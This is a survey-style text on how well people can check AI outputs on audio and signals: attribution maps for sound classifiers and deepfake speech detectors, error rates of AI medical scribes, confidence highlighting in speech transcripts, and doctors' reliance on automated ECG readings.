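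Suppose a classifier labels a recording of a dog barking in a noisy street as "dog" (the figures here are invented). With a mask that keeps the bark, the classifier might give "dog" a probability of 0.95 on the part kept and 0.10 on the remainder. If a and b equal 1, the first two terms add up to 0.05 − 2.30 = −2.25. With a mask that keeps the traffic instead, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.90, and the terms would add up to 1.61 − 0.11 = 1.50. Training would favour the first mask because its total is lower. The target is the classifier's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so the method also produces maps for wrong answers.

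On mixtures of two everyday sounds, the classifier gave 81% of the extracted sounds the same answer it had given the full mixture, compared with 35% for Listen-to-Interpret, an earlier listenable method. On single sounds with background noise, the figure was only 42%, still far above Listen-to-Interpret's. Paissan and colleagues also replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps from their method changed, as they should, but those from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, stayed practically the same, so they can't reveal much about what the classifier learned.

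Fifteen people rated the sounds extracted from nine recordings on a scale of 0 to 100. On five new mixtures, the listenable maps averaged 64.0 and Listen-to-Interpret averaged 50.8. An extra training step that kept the result closer to the original recording raised the maps' average to 66.7, but the classifier then recognised fewer of the extracted sounds (70% instead of 81%).

The participants saw the classifier's answer and rated how well the sound matched it, taking audio quality into account. A clean bark under the label "dog" would score well on both counts, whether or not the classifier had relied on it. Participants did not have to decide whether the classifier was right. Later versions relied on similar evidence. *LMAC-TD* (2024), which produces its explanations directly as waveforms, measured faithfulness and preference. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan,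 Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) extended the maps to classifiers that accept any label a user types, and relied on faithfulness scores and examples.

### Tying the evidence to speech sounds

Gupta and colleagues tried using the phoneme, a single speech sound such as "s", as a natural unit for highlighting speech. A speech recogniser marks where each phoneme starts and ends. Software adds up the attribution scores within each phoneme, keeps the few phonemes with the highest totals and highlights each one across all frequencies. An analyst can then read the result as a list of speech sounds to replay.

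To measure faithfulness, Gupta and colleagues removed the highlighted parts of the audio and recorded how far the detector's confidence fell. For voices from the FastSpeech 2 system, it fell by 0.35 when the map highlighted phonemes and by about 0.001 with the original integrated-gradients map. But removing random phonemes lowered it by 0.27, so most of the improvement came from removing whole speech sounds rather than from choosing the right ones. The researchers also claim that people find these maps easier to understand, but they did not test this on listeners. They base the claim on examples and on their experience that sounds like "s" are hard to synthesise.

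In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to highlight the moments in a recording that most influenced each of three detectors (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS). They chose 100 recordings, including 20 that all three detectors had confidently misjudged. Three researchers listened to the highlighted moments and labelled each detector's main cue as, for example, silence, breath, codec noise or a fault in a speech sound. This took about 40 person-hours, or 24 minutes per recording, which is far too long for routine review.

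The detectors performed about equally well but seemed to rely on different cues. AASIST responded mostly to pauses and background noise, CA-MHFA to brief faults in speech sounds, and SLS to word boundaries and missing frequencies. To test whether the detectors relied on these cues, Staněk and colleagues altered the cues across the full test set. They replaced most of the signal in the pauses with average silence from genuine recordings and smoothed over the loudest speech sounds. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real recordings.

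| | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted, nothing altered | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Fakes accepted, pauses replaced | 99.99% | 5.5% | 47.0% |
| Equal error rate, pauses replaced | 5.1% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Equal error rate, loud sounds smoothed | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The 99.99% shows that the pauses strongly affect AASIST's score, and Staněk and colleagues take it as direct confirmation that AASIST relies on them. However, the equal error rate rose by only one percentage point, because the change made both real and fake recordings look more genuine. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved a long way but d′ fell only from about 3.5 to 3.3, so AASIST could still separate fake from real speech almost as well as before. This may be partly because a tenth of the original signal remained in the pauses.

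Based on the labels, smoothing the speech sounds should have hurt CA-MHFA's performance most, but it did not hurt CA-MHFA and made AASIST much worse. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the smoothing itself and that CA-MHFA began relying on other consonants. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

The most practically useful finding is that all three detectors tended to call genuine recordings fake after heavy compression. An artificial version of the effect raised their false alarm rates from 4–5% to 8–12%. A reviewer who knows this can give less weight to a flag on a heavily compressed phone recording without interpreting any highlighting.

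### Explanations in words

Language models can turn attributions into sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to do this. The first describes the suspicious times and frequencies in the heat maps. The second receives this description, the recording and a list of the most influential acoustic features, and writes the explanation.

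Twenty people rated 600 of these explanations. Each person listened to five clips and read six explanations per clip, each written from different evidence. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 and chose the best of the six. Separately, Li and colleagues compared the times given in the explanations with the known positions of the fake speech.

| Evidence given to the language model | Correctness | Support in the audio | Specificity | Chosen as best, out of 5 | Named time wholly within fake speech |
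|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 3.15 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| Plus all attributions, one detector | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 49.2% |
| Plus all attributions, three detectors | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.30 | 1.50 | 29.5% |

Attribution was clearly better than the recording alone. However, raters most often preferred the explanations based on three detectors, even though these named the right time much less often than those based on one. Raters gave the two kinds almost the same score for correctness. They may not have been able to hear where the fake speech was, and specific detail may have sounded convincing.

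Li and colleagues told the raters that every clip was fake and asked how well each explanation matched the audio. The raters did not have to decide whether a clip was real, and they saw no explanations for real clips wrongly flagged as fake. The researchers had also kept only fakes that all their detection models classified correctly. The ratings therefore don't show whether the explanations would help a reviewer catch a detector's mistake or lead the reviewer to accept it.

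Invented evidence is a known problem with such explanations. *VeriSpoof* (2026) notes that the reasons audio language models give are usually not checked against the signal, and that one earlier system was trained on reasons written by a model that had already seen the right answers. *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning* (2026) describes fluent reasoning that doesn't match the recording. To address this, it adds known disturbances, such as noise or changes in volume, to the training audio and trains the model to base its reasons on them. Another language model scored the quality of the reasoning, so this test did not involve listeners either.

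*GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the claims easier to check by tying each one to part of a spectrogram. The system divides the spectrogram into 16 cells, picks the three most suspicious and describes each. The reference answers are the cells that differed most between genuine recordings and resynthesised copies. The system picked 39% of the correct cells, where random choice would give 19%, so most of its descriptions concern the wrong part of the spectrogram. A large difference between two spectrograms also need not be audible. Do and colleagues say that studies with listeners and practitioners are still needed.

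### Whether listeners judge better

Zhang and Lim did measure listeners' judgments. They recruited 175 people online to identify which of eight emotions an actor was expressing, and excluded 14 who never played a clip. The participants did not see the model's answer. There were five groups. The first had no help, and the second saw the bar marking the influential moments. The third could hear the same actor saying the same words with other emotions. The fourth could hear those clips and also read how the clips differed in qualities such as loudness, pitch and speaking rate. The fifth had all of these aids.

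The bar produced no improvement. Participants given comparison clips with written differences put more confidence on the correct emotion than those without help (p = 0.0007). The clips alone gave a weaker result that missed the researchers' strict threshold. People who had every aid rated the aids as helpful but did no better than those with none, so ratings alone would have wrongly favored the full set. Zhang and Lim suspect that the extra information distracted these participants.

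The successful aid gave people other clips to compare with the recording. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to an example of each and choosing the closest match. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. But the comparison clips were real recordings by the same actor, because the model's synthetic versions conveyed the intended emotion only 31% of the time. A reviewer would seldom have such recordings. Zhang and Lim also used only cases the model had classified correctly, so even this experiment did not test whether explanations help people catch the model's errors.

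Training might also teach listeners what to check. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) proposes teaching students which features of spoken English to listen for, because just explaining what deepfakes are had brought no significant improvement.

A plain spectrogram may help when people know what pattern to look for. Aviles-Solis, Storvoll and colleagues (2020), in *The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles*, asked 23 medical students to classify 30 lung recordings, first by ear and then with spectrograms. No AI model was involved, and the students had about four minutes of explanation beforehand. For crackles, which are short and easy to miss by ear, the median hit rate rose from 78% to 89%. The median false alarm rate fell from 24% to 14%, though that change could be due to chance. These figures imply a rise in d′ from about 1.5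 to 2.3. Average agreement with a panel of experts rose from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.56 for crackles and from 0.56 to 0.68 for wheezes, but few individual students improved significantly. Because all the students classified the recordings by ear first, some of the gain may have come from practice.

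## Transcripts and written notes in place of recordings

The most common way to make a recording quick to check is to transcribe it. A reviewer can skim a transcript, search it for a name and compare the first minute with the last. Software can also condense the transcript into a short note. But the transcript or note may differ from the conversation in ways that a reviewer can only detect by listening to the recording.

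Doctors now rely on AI medical scribes to write notes on their consultations. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes one used at a hospital in Amsterdam. A phone records the consultation, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript and the patient's chart. The draft appears within a minute, and the doctor corrects and signs it. The hospital keeps the recording for only a week.

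### What the text loses and adds

A transcript of a patient saying "I'm fine" doesn't show how the patient sounded. A physician quoted by TechTarget said that AI scribes leave out hesitation and body language, which doctors notice but nobody says aloud. A transcript also has to assign each remark to one speaker, which is difficult when people interrupt each other. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six AI scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. Two often failed to tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient.

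Written notes can also lose uncertainty. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible. The scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. People also make doubtful statements sound definite. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which a clinician's note turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a firm diagnosis.

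Scribes also add fluent statements that nobody made. Two of the three products in *One note in three* wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. One turned "started yesterday" into "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". When one patient's name was inaudible, the note listed it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy.

An omission is harder to notice than a patient called Gemzar, because nothing in the note looks wrong. In one of the consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice that followed from this diagnosis but left out the diagnosis itself. Someone who has only the note can't tell whether the scribe omitted the diagnosis or the clinician never made one. Sorin and Klang (2026) add in *AI Scribe Safety* that such gaps can spread after the note is signed, as other clinicians and AI tools copy or summarise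 it.

### How a misheard drug becomes a sentence

Meijer and de Jong's scribe turned *nebivolol*, a heart drug, into "patient rapporteert geen lol", Dutch for "patient reports no fun". They don't explain how this happened. A plausible explanation is that the recogniser didn't recognise the drug's name and wrote common words that sound like its ending. The language model would then have put these words into the usual form of a clinical note, where patients "report" things.

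The resulting sentence is grammatical and could pass for a complaint about low mood. The note now includes a symptom nobody mentioned and omits a drug the patient takes. A cardiologist who reads the draft right after the consultation might recognise the mistake, but a colleague who reads it a month later, when the recording no longer exists, has no reason to suspect that "no fun" was originally the name of a drug.

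More plausible substitutions are harder to catch. In *One note in three*, a scribe replaced Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. A note that said, for example, "Start cetirizine daily" would look correct, because cetirizine is a real drug that a doctor might well prescribe for itchy skin. To notice the error, the reviewer has to remember the consultation or listen to it again. Ha and colleagues found that a scribe had changed "Colles fracture", a broken wrist, to "dog fracture", an error that is probably safer because it is easier to notice.

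Some errors occur before the scribe processes anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tracked 20 mistakes that interpreters made in simulated consultations. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes, including 8 and 10 of the ten mistakes made in interpreting what the patient said. A reviewer who compared such a note with the English half of the conversation would find that they matched.

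### How often scribes make mistakes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might do if left uncorrected.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
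|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong inclusion (something said, but misattributed or included by accident) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated hallucinations as serious about twice as often. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in someone who doesn't have it.

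The true number could be higher. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and they judged their own notes without a recording, typically about four hours after the consultation. They would have missed any omission of something they had forgotten.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians had left 143 of these (14.9%) entirely unedited, and in the median note they had changed 9.0% of the words. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An unedited note is not necessarily an unread one, since 68% of the evaluated drafts had no reported problem. But light editing is not good evidence that a draft was accurate either. In a pilot at NYU Langone, which Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes, junior doctors edited AI-written hospital summaries less than those written by physicians. Senior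 doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. (That tool worked from medical records, not recordings.)

Error rates also depend on what the reviewer counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations, all acted or scripted, through three commercial scribes. One AI model proposed errors in the 565 resulting notes. It and a second model then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld at least one error in 31.3% of notes. The scribes had no patient records, which probably led to more invented names and dates. Excluding those errors, the figure was 24.8%.

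The researchers then had the model recheck the possible errors in 115 of the notes, telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected instead of rejecting anything defensible. The share of notes found to have an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians, working separately, upheld 32 of 33 errors that had passed the original, stricter check, but they also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors they saw. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree when someone points out a possible error.

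The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was in a case of back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and one had both people talking through masks.

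The scores measure general qualities such as organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they can't be converted into error rates. They may also depend on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study, using the scale from which this one was adapted, in which two ratings of the same emergency notes barely correlated (r = 0.07). Human notes are also an imperfect standard. For the companion paper, AI models compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found a material discrepancy in every note. The veterans study tested uncorrected drafts, so it doesn't show how good they would be after a doctor's review.

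### How many mistakes reviewers catch

In 2025, Biro and colleagues inserted errors into AI-drafted replies to patients' messages to see how many of the errors doctors would correct. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, which implies that 25% to 35% succeeded. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply.

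These physicians could check the draft against the patient's message beside it, yet they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This may not hold for consultation notes, which the reviewer can usually check only against memory. But a doctor who has just seen the patient knows more than one answering a stranger's message in a simulation. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with consultation notes.

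A 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, *For the record*, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Records of editing show what doctors correct. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of the passages, 40.0% involved edits to a test or procedure and 27.3% involved edits to medication, such as correcting "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement was, as when "due to" became "likely due to". That could mean that scribes seldom overstate certainty or that doctors seldom notice when they do. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with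 final notes but did not check either against a recording, so they could not count the errors that doctors missed.

### Highlighting doubtful words

A speech recogniser can mark the words it is least sure of, so that a reviewer knows where to look. At each step it gives every candidate word, or part of a word, a score *s*. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a candidate = e^s / (sum of e^s over all candidates)

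The confidence score is commonly the probability of the candidate the recogniser chose. It measures how far that candidate outscored the others, so it can be high even when the word is wrong. Suppose the doctor says "Cetraben", and the recogniser gives "cetirizine" a score of 5, "Cetraben" 3 and a third candidate 1. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the software highlights words below 0.70, it leaves "cetirizine" unmarked.

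Modern recognisers tend to be overconfident. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2 would lower the probability of "cetirizine" to 0.67, so the software would highlight it. But this also lowers the confidence of correct words, so it may do little to distinguish them from errors. Other systems train a second network to estimate confidence.

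*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, highlighting low-confidence words would have caught 36% to 64% of the errors, and 41% to 55% of the highlighted words would have been wrong. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript when they already knew which words were wrong.

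Much of the problem is that errors are uncommon. The widely used recogniser Whisper got about 8% of words wrong. At the best thresholds, highlighting caught 54% of these errors and marked only about 5% of the correct words, but correct words were so much more common that they made up half of the highlights. Highlighting also can't reveal omissions, because words that the recogniser left out have no score.

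Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 people correct German transcripts while the audio played, without being able to replay it. Each person worked once without highlighting, once with about 4% of words highlighted and once with 13–21% highlighted. They reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences between the three conditions could easily be due to chance. People were more likely to change highlighted words in the 4% version, so the highlighting did attract attention. Of the 16 who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they had come to ignore it.

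Earlier trials with older recognisers were only slightly more favourable. Kuhn and colleagues cite one in which highlighting slightly improved accuracy but did not affect speed, and another in which it drew attention away from unmarked errors. Highlighting might help a reviewer who can stop and replay the audio more than it helps people correcting live, although Kuhn and colleagues doubt this and did not test it. Highlighting is harder to apply to medical notes because the language model rewrites the transcript, so the sentences in the note no longer correspond to individual words with scores.

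### Sharing the correction

Several people can also correct a transcript together. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 20 groups of three corrected live captions for a ten-minute video. Every group improved the captions, and the average word error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%. Groups that took turns, or heard the audio at different delays, did about as well as those that all worked on the same text at once.

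The improvement matters to readers, because deaf and hard-of-hearing participants found captions with about 5% of words wrong clearly easier to understand than captions with about 10% wrong. But the editors rated their workload at 44 out of 100, compared with 13 for people who only watched the video, and answered 4 questions about its content correctly, compared with 5.5 for the viewers. No one corrected the captions alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much the second and third editors added. Individuals in the highlighting study removed nearly half of the errors, while these groups removed a third, but the two studies used different recordings.

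### Going back to the recording

Software could help more directly by linking each sentence in a note to the moment in the recording that supports it. A doctor who doubts "cetirizine" could click on the word and hear "Cetraben". Fok and Weld favour this kind of help because it lets the reviewer verify the answer. A missing link would also expose an invented examination, though the software might instead link it to an irrelevant moment.

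There is little direct evidence that such links help reviewers. The closest is *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used smart glasses to film 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Their AI scribe produced a report with images of the packaging and a full transcript. The scribe omitted 10 of 2,160 details, all of which could be recovered from the images and transcript. However, the researchers already knew which details were missing, and they did not measure how many a new reviewer would find or how long it would take.

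Without the video, the scribe left out 358 details. It recorded the strength and form of a medicine correctly 28% of the time, compared with 97% with video. This is presumably because people often showed the box without reading it aloud, so a link to the audio wouldn't supply the missing information.

A more basic weakness of links is that they don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers could detect omissions, using notes from which they had removed a known fact. When asked only to judge a note, the AI reviewers scored the incomplete version below the complete one just 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When facts had been added or altered instead, they scored the flawed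 version lower 79% to 94% of the time.

Checking fact by fact helped somewhat. One version flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did all the checking in a single request, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both have a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones) of about 1.2, so the second mainly flagged notes more readily. Both versions missed most omissions, and did badly when a fact missing from one section appeared under another heading. A person could follow the same procedure, but reading the whole transcript would take up much of the time the note was meant to save.

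## Checking AI readings of time series

Reading plotted signals takes training. Researchers have measured this skill best for the electrocardiogram (ECG), which software has helped doctors read since the 1950s.

### What a reader looks for

ECG machines usually print the trace at 25 millimetres per second and 10 millimetres per millivolt, so a one-millimetre square covers 0.04 seconds and 0.1 millivolts. A normal heartbeat appears as a small P wave from the heart's upper chambers, then a tall spike from the lower chambers, then a broader T wave as the lower chambers recover.

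The reader of an ECG checks how fast and how regular the beats are, measures the gaps between the waves and looks at the waves' shapes. An irregular rhythm without P waves suggests atrial fibrillation, which can lead to a stroke. A gap of more than five small squares between the start of the P wave and the start of the spike means the signal is slow to reach the lower chambers. If the line just after the spike sits too high in neighbouring leads, an artery that supplies the heart may be blocked.

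Conventional ECG software measures the same things and compares them with fixed limits. According to Emergency Medicine Cases, an education site for emergency doctors, the software labels only the abnormalities it measures. It has no information about the patient's symptoms and can't compare the trace with the patient's older ones. A reviewer who has an earlier ECG can make that comparison.

### How often doctors misread ECGs

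NEJM Journal Watch summarises a systematic review of 78 studies, with more than 10,000 participants, that tested people on reading ECGs.

| Readers | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 42% |
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 56% |
| Practising physicians | 69% |
| Cardiologists and cardiology fellows | 75% |

Teaching helped, but median accuracy afterwards was still only 67%. Accuracy also depends on the condition. *Assessment of the competence in electrocardiographic interpretation among Arabic resident doctors* reports an online test of 630 residents in eight countries. Among the residents, 76.7% recognised a complete heart block and 71.1% recognised atrial fibrillation, but only 56.6% recognised atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's upper chambers.

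These figures come from tests, where readers usually know less about the patient than they would on a ward. The answer key can be wrong too. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* used cardiologists' readings as the correct answers, though it acknowledges that cardiologists are right only about 75% of the time, so some of the "errors" may be cases where the cardiologist was wrong.

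### How often the software misreads them

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) tested one widely used device on 526 adults with heart complaints. Trained medical students read each trace first, and two cardiologists then verified their readings without seeing the device's. The device misread 208 of the ECGs (39.5%). It mistook one patient's pacemaker for atrial flutter and described the normal pause after another patient's early beats as a serious heart block.

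Kraik and colleagues sorted 193 of the misread ECGs by type of error and do not account for the other 15. The paper's other percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of these 193, not of all the ECGs. Of the 193, 112 had a missed abnormality and 111 had a falsely reported one, so at least 30 had both. The device missed signs of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) in 43 ECGs, which is 22.3% of the 193, as the paper reports, but 8.2% of all the ECGs. Neither figure is a miss rate, which would require the number of patients whose ECG really showed ischaemia. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the device falsely reported an arrhythmia, giving 28% of cases in the abstract and 21.2% in the results table.

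Kraik and colleagues cite another audit in which a device misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs, about 10%. The gap between 10% and 39% may reflect differences in the devices, the patients or how strictly each audit defined an error. An audit that counts every questionable label will find far more errors than one that counts only dangerous ones. In the 2025 audit, the device misread 46% of ECGs from people aged 60 or over and 32% of those from younger people.

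### What a wrong reading does to the doctor

On average, people read ECGs more accurately when they see the computer's reading. *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs* (2023), a review, reports accuracy improvements ranging from 10.9% for cardiology trainees to 19.9% for medical students. But in the experiment in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single incorrect suggestion made readers substantially less accurate, while a single correct one made them more accurate. The readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more extreme case in mammography, where wrong suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience.

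A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose doctors read 70% of ECGs correctly on their own, 85% when they see a correct computer reading and 45% when they see a wrong one. If the computer is right 90% of the time, the doctors will average 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 45, or 81%, which is 11 points better than on their own. The computer would lower their average only if it were wrong on more than 37.5% of ECGs. But when the computer is wrong, which is the only time a reviewer is needed, the doctors do 25 points worse than they would on their own.

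*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software diagnosed one of these two conditions in 988 Swedish primary care patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the wrong diagnoses uncorrected, which implies that they caught about 60%, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need. The study covered only positive diagnoses, not conditions that the software missed. Missed conditions are probably harder to catch, as are omissions from a medical note.

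*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians had changed about 30% of the automated readings. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Without an independent reading of the same ECGs, nobody can tell whether the most experienced physicians changed fewer readings than the 16-to-23-year group because they were better at leaving correct readings alone or because they were less inclined to check.

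Doctors sound more sceptical of the software in interviews than the Swedish records suggest. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians, most of whom did not trust automatic readings. Several had learned in training to ignore them. One junior doctor described being terrified when the machine reported a major heart attack that they could not find in the trace. Doctors who believe they ignore the computer may still follow it, though the Swedish doctors were a different group and may have trusted it more.

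### When the AI reads better than the reviewer

Newer systems learn from large collections of ECGs instead of applying fixed limits. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, the smartphone app PMcardio, with three interventional cardiologists, the specialists who open blocked arteries. The study used 33 ECGs from patients with suspected heart attacks. X-ray imaging of the arteries later showed that 13 of the patients had a blocked or nearly blocked artery, so the comparison did not depend on another doctor's opinion of the ECG.

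| | Blockages flagged, of 13 | False alarms, of 20 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Cardiologist 2 | 11 | 10 | 1.02 |
| Cardiologist 3 | 8 | 9 | 0.42 |
| PMcardio | 13 | 8 | 2.02 |

(The d′ values follow from the counts, with the app's 13 hits entered as 12.5.)

The app's lead is large, but the sample is small and favours the app. Emergency doctors had sent these ECGs to a cardiologist because they could not interpret them, so the set consists of traces that people find hard. A set of traces that the software had failed to interpret might have given the opposite result. The cardiologists also judged the traces without knowing the patients' symptoms, which they would normally know.

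Even so, the result complicates oversight. The app would have sent eight patients without a blockage for an emergency procedure, and a reviewer's job would be to prevent this. But a cardiologist who separates blocked from open arteries with a d′ of 1 or less would also overrule many of the app's correct alarms. In one case, the app found a blockage that all three cardiologists had missed. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test the cardiologists and the app together, so how often cardiologists would overrule correct alarms is unknown.

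Some models predict conditions that no reader can see in the ECG trace. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (Elantary and Othman, 2025) reviews several. One uses an ECG with a normal rhythm to estimate whether the patient has had atrial fibrillation at some other time. Another estimates whether the heart pumps too weakly, which doctors normally check with an ultrasound scan. The first has an AUC of 0.87 and the second 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 and 2.1.

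When a model predicts from an ECG that a patient's heart is pumping weakly, a cardiologist who sees nothing wrong in the trace can't tell whether the model is right. She has to order a heart ultrasound to check. This worked well in the EAGLE trial of more than 22,000 patients in American primary care, where doctors found more new cases of weak pumping when an AI system screened the ECGs. A prediction that a patient has already had atrial fibrillation is harder to check, because the patient may wear a monitor for weeks without having another episode. If a model predicts atrial fibrillation within the next year, there is nothing to find yet, so the reviewer can only decide whether the model's record on earlier patients justifies a test or a treatment.

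### Highlighting moments and frequencies

An explanation might at least show what the model responded to. The clinicians Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed mostly cared more about accuracy than explanations, but liked seeing the relevant part of an ECG in colour. One said that the colouring "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is a reason for caution because wrong conclusions come with colouring too.

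In a toy example for comparing the methods, a vibration sensor on a machine gives five readings of 1, 2, 6, 2 and 1. A model raises an alarm if their average is above 2.1. Here the average is 2.4, so it raises one.

Highlighting methods such as LIME and SHAP alter parts of a single series many times and record how the model's output changes. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights to set the colours. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts according to how much each contributes in different combinations. In the toy example, replacing the 6 with a background value of 1 lowers the average by 1.0, replacing either 2 lowers it by 0.2, and replacing a 1 changes nothing, so the highlighting correctly falls on the spike.

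Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) note in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* that, in real signals, the coloured highlighting often covers broad stretches in which many moments seem equally important. The highlighting also shows where the model responded, but not what it responded to. If a motor hums at a low pitch when healthy and a high pitch when worn, the highlighting may cover the same two seconds in both cases.

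Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, address this by highlighting frequencies as well as moments. Their system, SpectralX, first turns the series into a spectrogram. It then makes 2,000 altered copies, in each of which it replaces ten randomly chosen cells of the spectrogram with the signal's typical background. It turns every copy back into an ordinary series and gives it to the classifier. The score of a cell is:

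score = average of (probability of the class for the altered copy − probability for the original)

The average includes only the copies in which that cell was among the ten. The cell with the most negative score matters most, so the system sets it aside and repeats the process to find the next. A second procedure starts from pure background and adds cells instead. The best-performing version combines the scores from both procedures. The user then sees both the original curve and the curve with the important component removed.

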